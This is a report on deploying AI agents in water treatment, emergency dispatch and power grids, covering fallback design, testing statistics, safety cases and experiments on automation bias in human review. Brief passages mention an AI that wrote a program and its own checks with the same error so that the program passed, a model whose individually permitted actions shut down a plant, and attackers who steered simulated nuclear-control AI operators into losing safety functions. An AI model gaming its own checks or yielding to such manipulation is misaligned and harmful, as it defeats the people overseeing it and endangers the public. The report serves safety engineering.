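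The agencies also recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the control network. One-way links can enforce this, so an attacker who takes over the AI system gains no permanent route to the pumps. This works well for decision support, such as the agencies' example of a maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything.

Direct control is harder to fit into this arrangement because the water agent's commands must get back into the plant. The utility's own server could collect the proposed settings, check them against the limits, and forward only acceptable ones. The model would then never open a connection into the control network. This would make an attack harder, but the server would not catch a bad setting within the permitted range.

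The agencies advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for example when the AI system's performance falls too low. They leave the numbers to the owner. The invented utility could switch to conventional control after two rejected settings in a week, or after ten minutes without a response from the model. Conventional software should make the switch, since a model that is performing badly may also be bad at detecting the problem.

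Operators should be able to disable AI features under conditions the owner agrees with the supplier. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether a product can work on the plant's premises or without continuous internet access. They also want suppliers to disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Anthropic's standard contract terms do not include such a promise, so the utility would have to negotiate one.

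Finally, the agencies note that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Owners should add these failure states to their existing safety and incident procedures, including instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. At the utility, separate instructions might cover a model that has stopped responding and a model that still responds but proposes strange doses. The second case is more dangerous because the control screen may look normal.

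The guidance is voluntary. Its contributors were BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. Most of the named companies sell security products, and none is a major developer of general-purpose models, which may help explain why the advice is much more specific about network connections than about a model's error rate. The agencies don't say which safety integrity level a limit or fallback should meet, so two utilities could follow the advice and end up with very different levels of protection.

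### Making the fallback work

A fallback is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the main system. If the same event disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Two ransomware attacks in 2021, neither involving AI, show both outcomes. At a wastewater plant in Maine, the local controls kept working, so staff ran the treatment by hand and made more frequent rounds until they restored the control computer. At a facility in Nevada, the ransomware affected the backup systems as well as the main monitoring system, according to CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems*.

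Manual operation can become a burden. During the attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026, intruders changed controllers' passwords and locked operators out. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period and that the attacks led to boil-water notices. A utility whose fallback is one night operator might manage for a few hours but not for a week.

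The best first fallback for the water agent is probably conventional automation, which many plants already have. A simple controller can start a pump when the tank is low and adjust the chlorine dose to the flow and the measured chlorine level. It may use more electricity than the agent, but it needs no remote model and leaves the operator free to deal with the fault. Manual control can be the second fallback.

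Staff also need practice running the plant without AI. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to do this. They suggest training staff to check the AI's outputs against other sensors or their own senses. The utility could also switch the agent off for one day a month. This would use a little more electricity, but staff would find a missing password or a stuck valve before an emergency.

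### Uses with no safe state

In some situations, equipment cannot stop safely because, as Rausand points out, it is safe only while something continuously controls it. An aircraft's flight controls are a typical example. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that if such a control system fails dangerously, an accident follows unless another safeguard intervenes.

Even the waterworks partly fits this description. If the agent stops responding, holding the last chlorine dose is safe only until the source water changes. Closing the outlet keeps bad water out of the pipes, but the pressure in them eventually drops. The utility therefore has a series of temporary safe states, and the fallback must take over before the last one ends.

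Sorting emergency calls is harder still. A controller can reject a chlorine dose of 20 milligrams per litre, but no number separates a safe priority from an unsafe one. A low priority is correct for a sprained ankle but could be fatal for a heart attack. Stopping the software isn't safe on its own, because calls keep coming. Giving every doubtful call a high priority isn't safe either. Suppose 10 of 100 calls are life-threatening, and the software puts all 10 in the top category along with 20 others. The top category then holds three times as many calls as it should, and a heart attack patient may wait behind people with less urgent problems.

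The best available answer is to set limits on things that can be measured. A dispatch centre can limit waiting time, for example, even though it can't set such a limit on medical judgement. Simple software could alert a dispatcher to any call that nobody has looked at within 60 seconds, whatever priority the model gave it. Another fixed rule could move a call to the top of the list if the transcript includes words such as "not breathing". Both rules would work independently of the model's ranking, though the keyword rule and the model might depend on the same faulty transcript. In a major disaster, nearly every call might exceed the time limit, and the list would then be little better than one sorted by order of arrival.

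The centre could also restrict the model to raising the priority that a dispatcher or a conventional set of questions has already assigned. The model could then never lower the priority of a heart attack, although it could still push one down the list by raising too many other calls. A cap on the number of calls it may raise in an hour would limit that problem, but on a busy night it would also prevent the model from raising some genuine emergencies.

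The fallback for call sorting has to be ready within seconds. Dispatchers could keep asking the conventional questions on every call, so that a usable priority order always exists if the model fails. This would lose some of the time the model was supposed to save, and a centre under financial pressure may be tempted to drop the questions.

A dispatch centre may also be tempted to cut the staff it would need if the AI failed. Suppose a centre receives 60 calls an hour and each takes a dispatcher four minutes, so it needs at least four dispatchers. AI cuts the time to three minutes, and the centre reduces its staff to three. When the software fails, three dispatchers can handle only 45 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 15 callers an hour. A centre that wants a fallback must therefore keep a fourth dispatcher available, and should not count that salary as a saving from AI.

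The grid operator who must decide which circuits to disconnect has somewhat better options. Disconnecting nothing can let the failure spread, and disconnecting everything causes the blackout the operator wants to avoid. But conventional software can calculate how a proposed change would affect the load on the remaining lines and reject any plan that cuts off a listed hospital. These checks don't rely on the model's reasoning, but they could still miss a danger that isn't in the grid data, such as a patient at home whose breathing machine depends on one of the circuits.

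## Testing before use: what trials can show

The dose-limit calculation assumed that the water agent chooses an unsafe setting once in 100,000 actions. The utility can learn the true rate only by testing the agent, and confirming a rate that low takes a very large number of trials. Published trials of language models in chemical plants and emergency medicine are far too small to do this, although some found dangerous errors that an average score would not reveal.

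### A test sequence for the water agent

CISA and its partners advise owners to test AI in stages. Owners should start on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repetition, and then move to more realistic equipment that isn't part of the working plant. They should continue testing in production only after they have tested enough outside it. The agencies don't say how many trials are enough or what counts as a pass, so the invented utility would have to decide both.

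The water plant's operator should set the pass mark before the first test, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the agent achieves. One requirement could be that the chlorine level in water leaving the plant never falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre, even in heavy rain, with a broken sensor or after a lost connection. Dangerous errors also need their own pass mark, because a system can be more accurate overall and still make more of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review, describes a system (not a language model) that was right 60.8 percent of the time, against 47.6 percent for call-centre specialists. But it also rated 8.1 percent of patients as less urgent than they were, against 6.7 percent for the specialists.

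The integrator next tests the agent in simulation, connecting it to a software model of the waterworks in which tank levels and chlorine readings respond to the agent's commands. *OperAItor* (2026), which presents a framework for AI operation of chemical plants, explains that this response matters because equipment may be able to carry out an action that is still wrong for the current state of the process. A simulator can also simulate 500 storms in an afternoon, but it includes only the problems its programmers thought of.

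In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the utility connects real controllers of the type installed in its plant to software that simulates the pumps and tanks. The test can reveal a controller that reads a dose in the wrong unit or a command that arrives too late.

The agent can then run alongside the staff without affecting the plant. It receives live readings and proposes settings, which the software records but doesn't send. CISA and its partners don't mention this stage, but it is the first to test the agent on real data, including readings from dirty sensors and changes in demand on public holidays. It can't show how the agent would respond to the effects of its own settings, because they are never applied. If the agent proposes too little chlorine at 2 a.m., the operator's dose keeps the water safe, and the next reading looks normal.

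Limited live use fills that gap. The agent might control one pump during the day shift, with the dose limits active and an operator watching, and take on more work only if it keeps meeting the pass marks. After any change to the model, its instructions or the equipment, the utility repeats the earlier tests. Some designs automate this kind of check. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), every change a language model proposes must be shown to be safe in simulation before it reaches the machine.

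### How many trials are enough?

Suppose each action has the same chance *p* of being unsafe, and the actions are independent of one another. The chance of *n* safe actions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the agent would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

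| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free actions needed | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

The utility would therefore need about eight years without an unsafe setting to support the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000. One unsafe setting during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 actions, or 13 years.

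A simulator is much faster. If each action takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent can complete 300,000 actions in a little over eight hours. But the result applies to the real waterworks only to the extent that the simulated one behaves like it.

In real operation, consecutive actions face nearly the same conditions, so they aren't independent tests. If the agent is most likely to fail when a storm muddies the source water, the number of storms matters more than the number of actions. With five such storms a year, eight years without a failure would cover only 40 storms, and the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent of storms.

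Two papers from 1993 showed how severe this limit is for software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as aircraft controls, which must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate would take one machine about 340,000 years. Combining several separately written programs does not avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently also takes an infeasible amount of testing.

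Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for a given time without failure, and there is no other evidence about its reliability, we should expect only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failure. After eight years without failure at the waterworks, for example, the chance of another eight would be about even.

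### Trials in industrial control and on the power grid

One of the most encouraging results comes from *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), which tested whether models could keep a simulated chemical plant running when faults pushed it out of its normal range. The models could choose only from a list of permitted actions, such as changing a controller's target within set bounds, and could not move valves directly. Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different sensor noise.

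| What supervised the basic controllers | Runs that stayed within safety limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Conventional advanced control | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |

The plant's automatic shutdown stayed in place, so when a run failed, the plant stopped rather than exploded. The 39 successes rule out only failure rates above about 7.7 percent. That figure holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of what a plant will face, but Alhazmi selected them. The developers have since replaced all three models with newer versions.

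The plant needed no help in 60 of the runs with AI supervision, but the models intervened in 42 of them. These interventions were nearly always harmless, but in one run GLM-5.2 drained a vessel until the plant shut down. Each of its actions was permissible alone, so the software, which checked proposals one by one, did not reject any of them. The water utility could avoid this problem by limiting the chlorine level as well as the size of each dose change.

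A fixed table of rules, using the same controls, also kept the plant within its limits. It identified the cause of the problem in 2 of 15 dangerous runs, while Sonnet 5 at high effort identified it in all 15. The trial therefore supports using a model to explain faults to operators, but it doesn't show that the plant needed a model to stay safe. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether an established technology would work before they choose AI.

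Models have done worse at writing the programs that run inside industrial controllers. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with simulated factory machinery and tested the programs under 473 combinations of task and conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of easy cases but 25 percent of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. The researchers' reference programs succeeded in every case. The models had to write each program in one attempt without running it, which is harder than how engineers normally work.

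A program could also finish its job while breaking a safety rule, for example by moving a part when movement was forbidden. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke such rules in 65 percent of the cases involving positioning machines and 32 percent of those involving handling objects. Even among programs that had passed a check of their format and connections, 37 percent of cases ended in a failed task or a broken safety rule. One AI system wrote both a program and the checks for it, and the program passed because both contained the same mistake about a sensor.

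Three of the models tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, already have successors, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at a particular job. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out after GPT-5.5, did better than it on the easy tasks but worse on the hard ones.

Trials on the power grid are further from real operation. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents must find the equipment failures that would most endanger a simulated grid and propose remedies. A hidden program recalculates the physics, so an agent can't pass with a convincing but false report. The agents differed in how many dangerous failures they found and in whether evidence backed their reports. The simulated grid is in a steady state, so the trials provide little evidence about emergencies in which an operator has two minutes to save a failing line.

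*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tests each action in isolation first and reverses it if something goes wrong. It performed well on standard test networks, and the paper calls it suitable for critical infrastructure. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since test networks have no broken sensors or hostile messages unless someone adds them.

None of the grid-agent evaluations surveyed in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) corrupts the data that both the agent and its safety check rely on. In the water example, this would mean never testing the agent and its dose limit with a fault in the chlorine sensor they share. The survey also mentions an experiment in which attackers used a series of messages to make AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room lose critical safety functions. The 3/*n* rule does not bound the risk from such attacks, because an attacker looks for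 the rare input that causes a failure.

### Trials in emergency triage, call sorting and disaster response

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. Each model assigned every patient one of five urgency levels, and the researchers measured agreement with physicians' assignments on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest score, 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant had the lowest, 0.176. All seven scored well below the 0.8 that the researchers required for strong agreement.

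The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did, which wastes resources but is usually the safer mistake. On a second task, predicting who needed to stay in hospital, GPT-5 Instant found fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. The researchers also left out answers in an unusable format, which made up 9.6 percent of DeepSeek's, although an answer that the software can't read is a failure in a live emergency department. Newer versions have replaced all seven models.

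Trials of triage tools should count errors among the most urgent patients separately, because if such patients are rare, a tool can underrate many of them and still have a good overall score. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used 10,030 emergency cases to evaluate triage tools for patients and found that underestimates of urgency were concentrated in the most urgent group. One tool rated 45.1 percent of these patients at least two levels too low.

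More recent models make this mistake too. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three companies have since released newer models. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the Greek hospital because the cases differ. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that agreement with human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 across earlier triage studies. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published score will hold for its own patients.

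Most triage tests give the model a finished record, while a dispatcher learns the facts one at a time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Information that came after the patient's first complaint did not improve the models' ratings. This would be dangerous on an emergency line, where a caller might first report an upset stomach and mention chest pain a minute later.

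There is little evidence from emergency calls. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, and only two used a language model as the main system. One of these, *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage* (Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4o Mini on prioritising real ambulance requests from a large city. Its priorities matched the paramedics' 76.5 percent of the time, and 93.8 percent of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. GPT-4o Mini is now several generations old, and the study did not track patient outcomes.

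The other study, *DispatchMAS*, used language models to simulate conversations between callers and dispatchers. According to Lee and colleagues, the advice was appropriate in 91 percent of the simulated cases. A simulated caller may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person on a bad line. None of the 11 studies that developed their own prediction models tested them on independent data from elsewhere.

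A translation system needs separate testing in each language, because good results in Spanish, for example, would reveal little about its accuracy in Somali. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines the introduction of a system that translates text messages to the US emergency number and is advertised as covering 55 languages. To rule out serious errors in more than 1 percent of messages, a centre would need 300 error-free messages in each language, or 16,500 in total.

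Tests for disaster response mostly measure knowledge or forecasts. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes DisasterQA, a set of 707 multiple-choice questions about response practice. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) compares GPT and Gemini models that are now out of date, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two conventional methods of predicting how many people a wildfire will require the next day and what it will cost. Predicting 100 firefighters too few is more dangerous than predicting 100 too many, but a test that only averages the size of the errors would count both equally.

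### When the model or its inputs change

A test result applies to the version of a system that was tested. *ALLMTS* (2026) compared a new triage system with two earlier ones, but the models behind both earlier systems had been retired, so the researchers had to run the old methods on GPT-5.2. The old methods scored 70 and 58 percent on 50 cases. Those scores are for a new combination of method and model, so they neither confirm nor refute the original results.

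Under the strict approach, the water utility restarts its count at zero whenever the developer changes the model. If this happens every six months, each version completes about 18,000 actions. Even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,000, so the utility could never show through live use that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, however many years it ran the agent.

Engineers could keep part of the earlier work by running both versions on the same 100,000 recorded readings. If the two produce the same setting in 99.9 percent of cases, the engineers need to examine only the 100 differences. But the comparison can't show how the new version would behave in conditions missing from the recordings. If the contract required notice of model changes, the utility would at least have time to make this comparison.

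Test results can also become outdated even if the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues warn that dispatch systems may get worse as terminology, procedures and the mix of patients change, and call for version control and continued monitoring. At the waterworks, a new reservoir with different water could have the same effect. The utility would need to repeat the tests that depend on water quality, but probably not those that check whether a controller accepts a command.

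### Safety cases

No single test covers all of this, so engineers in some industries combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The utility's main claim might be that the agent will make the water unsafe no more than once in 100 years, supported by four smaller ones:

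- An independent controller blocks dangerous doses, as regular tests of its upper and lower limits show.
- The agent rarely requests such a dose, according to the simulations and the log of rejected settings.
- Conventional control takes over if the agent fails, as staff confirm in monthly drills.
- Nobody changes the model without a retest, as the version records show.

This format helps reviewers find gaps. In the earlier failure example, a reviewer who asked for evidence of the lower limit would have found none. Such evidence is often missing for language models. *From Detection to Action* (2026) observes that the corrective actions these models propose for industrial plants rarely come with auditable records or explicit checks against the plant's safety limits.

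A safety case can also give false comfort, since the people who write it usually want the system approved. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

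Nuclear sites in the UK must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. For safety systems that depend on software, the nuclear regulator expects evidence that the developer built the software to a high standard and an independent assessment of the finished product. An integrator could commission the independent assessment but would struggle to document how another company trained the model. The joint nuclear principles of 2024 would at least let the integrator match the effort to the risk.

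Aviation authorities put much weight on whether a system changes in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that stop learning before they enter service, and the agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate. A remote language model usually doesn't learn from the pump settings it chooses, but replacing the model without notice would undermine the trial evidence in much the same way.

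### Can a general-purpose model meet this standard?

Sceptics can argue that no one can honestly make a safety case for a general-purpose model, because it has no complete specification and accepts any text as input. If NASA's engineers could not prove by testing that a small flight-control program was reliable enough, an integrator is unlikely to prove it for a language model.

The objection applies to the model alone, but a safety case covers the whole plant. Suppose the utility accepts unsafe water once in 100 years. If it relied only on the agent, the 3/*n* rule would require 300 failure-free years. If an independent limit blocked all but 1 in 100 unsafe settings, the agent could choose an unsafe setting once a year and the utility would still meet its target. Three years without an unsafe choice by the agent would support that rate.

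Technicians also need evidence that the limit works, but this is much easier to get. They can send the controller 300 forbidden commands in an afternoon. They must still repeat the tests regularly and keep the limit independent of the agent.

A narrow scope helps for the same reason. Alhazmi's models could choose only from a short list of actions, so nobody had to prove what they would do with direct control of a valve. The utility could likewise accept only numbers from the agent, so any other text it produced would never reach the pumps.

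This reply is much weaker for emergency calls, which have no equivalent of the dose limit. A dispatch centre could try to show that the software makes fewer dangerous errors than its current procedure. That may take thousands of calls, but not millions. It would be easier if the model were only allowed to raise a call's priority, as suggested earlier. If the model were also allowed to lower it, the centre would need strong evidence about the model itself, which trials so far don't provide.

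## Experiments on human review

When testing can't show that a model is reliable enough, developers and lawmakers often require human review, in which a person checks each output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Review works only if that person notices the errors that matter. In recent experiments, professionals often missed them, and some abandoned their own correct answers because an AI system gave different ones.

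### Automation bias, vigilance and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An operator may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) warns that nuclear safety reviewers may treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that there is no problem, even if the system could not have detected one.

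The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only approved chlorine settings for a year may struggle to choose one.

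In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system during a simulated flight. The volunteers missed far more failures when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The difference appeared only when they also had other tasks to do.

Some recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the fall.

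### What professionals do with wrong advice

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports the experiment closest to an operational emergency, in which 32 pilots had to choose an airport for an unplanned landing. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, which the pilots should have avoided because of traffic. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover, compared with six, four and three in the three groups of eight that each used a different AI design. If the AI had no effect, a gap as large as one against six would arise only about 2 percent of the time, but the smaller gaps could easily be chance. In the other two scenarios, the groups made similar choices.

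*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after statistical adjustment. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice but not the overall effect of the tool.

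Long experience reduces the errors that wrong AI suggestions cause but does not eliminate them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

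| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Recommendations* | 32 pilots | No AI, against AI that favoured the wrong airport | 12.5%, against 37.5–75% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | Correct AI advice, against wrong advice in half the cases | 9.5%, against 23.9% (first-choice diagnosis) |
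| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Correct suggestion, against a wrong one | 17.7%, against 54.5% (very experienced readers) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Own answer, against final answer after seeing the AI's | 29.2%, against 17.4% |

The last row comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Physicians working in dermatology answered exam-style questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the tool helped them on balance.

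The same counts show that the physicians reviewed the AI's answers poorly. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent) and the physicians in 82.6 percent, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. They ended with the right answer in only 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. The comparison may favor the AI, because the questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, and the physicians had no patient to examine.

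In a much larger experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients, with and without an AI prediction of an emergency. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers, reports that participants separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100 percent means that participants were, on average, more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Participants made these mistakes even on cases they handled easily without AI.

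AI advice can improve decisions even when some of it is wrong. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of serious injury with a time limit. The clinicians were more likely to choose correctly with AI information and recommendations than without AI, although some recommendations were wrong. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made an initial decision, so they often used it to check their own reasoning.

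### From hospitals to control rooms

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, so applying it to a waterworks or an emergency line requires caution. The grid company TenneT has tested an AI tool for relieving overloaded power lines with all eight senior operators who use it. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that every operator could complete the set tasks, though some needed help. But the test included no situations in which the AI gave poor advice, so it did not measure whether the operators would notice poor advice.

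*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), an experiment in a simulated control room, found that decision support can improve performance and reduce workload, but that operators may become less aware of what the plant is doing as they come to depend on the guidance. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) studied the daily work of specialist emergency dispatchers and did not measure errors. It reports the view that oversight is meaningful only if the dispatcher has been able to review the information from the call, which a dispatcher who sees only a ranked list can't do.

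Some experiments probably overstate how often professionals would accept bad advice. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged unfamiliar subjects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the general public in 9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

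Calculations based on data from lay volunteers therefore need checking before a utility relies on them. Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* estimates how accurate an AI system must be for nurses to use it safely, but its data on reliance come from online workers who predicted the results of speed dates. Tajima calls the resulting thresholds illustrative. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, offers a better example for control rooms. It ran experiments with novices, then checked the findings by testing formerly licensed operators in a full simulator.

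### Rare errors and short deadlines

Suppose an operator at the hypothetical water utility reviews all 100 changes the agent proposes each day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The operator would see a wrong setting about once every ten days. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, half of the recommendations in the affected group were wrong, so an attentive physician had plenty of reason to be suspicious.

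Errors are harder to find when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Reading a chlorine setting is a different task, and wrong settings at the utility are ten times rarer still. But if the utility's operator also missed 30 percent, about 11 of the roughly 36 wrong settings each year would get through.

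The operator's own mistakes also discourage careful review. Over ten days, the agent makes 999 good proposals and one bad one. If the operator catches the bad one but also rejects 1 percent of the good ones, about ten of the 11 rejections will be mistaken. Colleagues may conclude that the agent is nearly always right and the operator is slowing the work down, and the operator may start to agree.

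Time pressure changes how people use advice, but not always how often they accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. With AI, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. A time limit did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

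Mastrianni and colleagues review experiments with non-experts, which suggest that people in a hurry tend to stay too close to advice they see before deciding, and are less likely to accept a correction once they have decided. A grid operator with two minutes to save a failing line could therefore make either mistake, depending on when the recommendation appears.

### Which remedies help

Asking people to record their own decision before they see the advice has had mixed results as a remedy. The physicians in Chanda's study did this and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, this approach can make people less willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

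Working out each setting independently also takes time. If the water operator needed five minutes per setting, 100 settings would take eight hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than a normal shift, and the utility would gain little from having the agent. The method suits a few important decisions better than many routine ones.

Explanations have often failed to counter bad AI advice. In the nursing experiment, notes highlighting relevant patient data did little to offset a misleading prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "overruled everything else", according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). *AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

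A convincing explanation can even make reviewers more likely to abandon a correct answer. When physicians in Chanda's study saw a wrong AI answer and thought none of its sources supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The gap is large, although the numbers are small and the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

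Explanations seem more useful when they let experts check what the system considered. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents direct simulated aircraft and could see which other aircraft an agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent was too cautious about a plane that was catching up with another at only 12 knots. The sessions did not measure whether seeing this information reduced errors. For the water operator, a display of the readings behind a setting would probably be more useful than a fluent paragraph justifying it.

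Showing reviewers how uncertain the model is has produced one of the better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group. The trial can't show which of the two signals helped, and the traffic light could turn green when all the models make the same mistake.

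A system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians and found that withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong advice but led them to miss more cases that needed attention. At the waterworks, the operator should therefore take a measurement when the system gives no recommendation, rather than assume that all is well.

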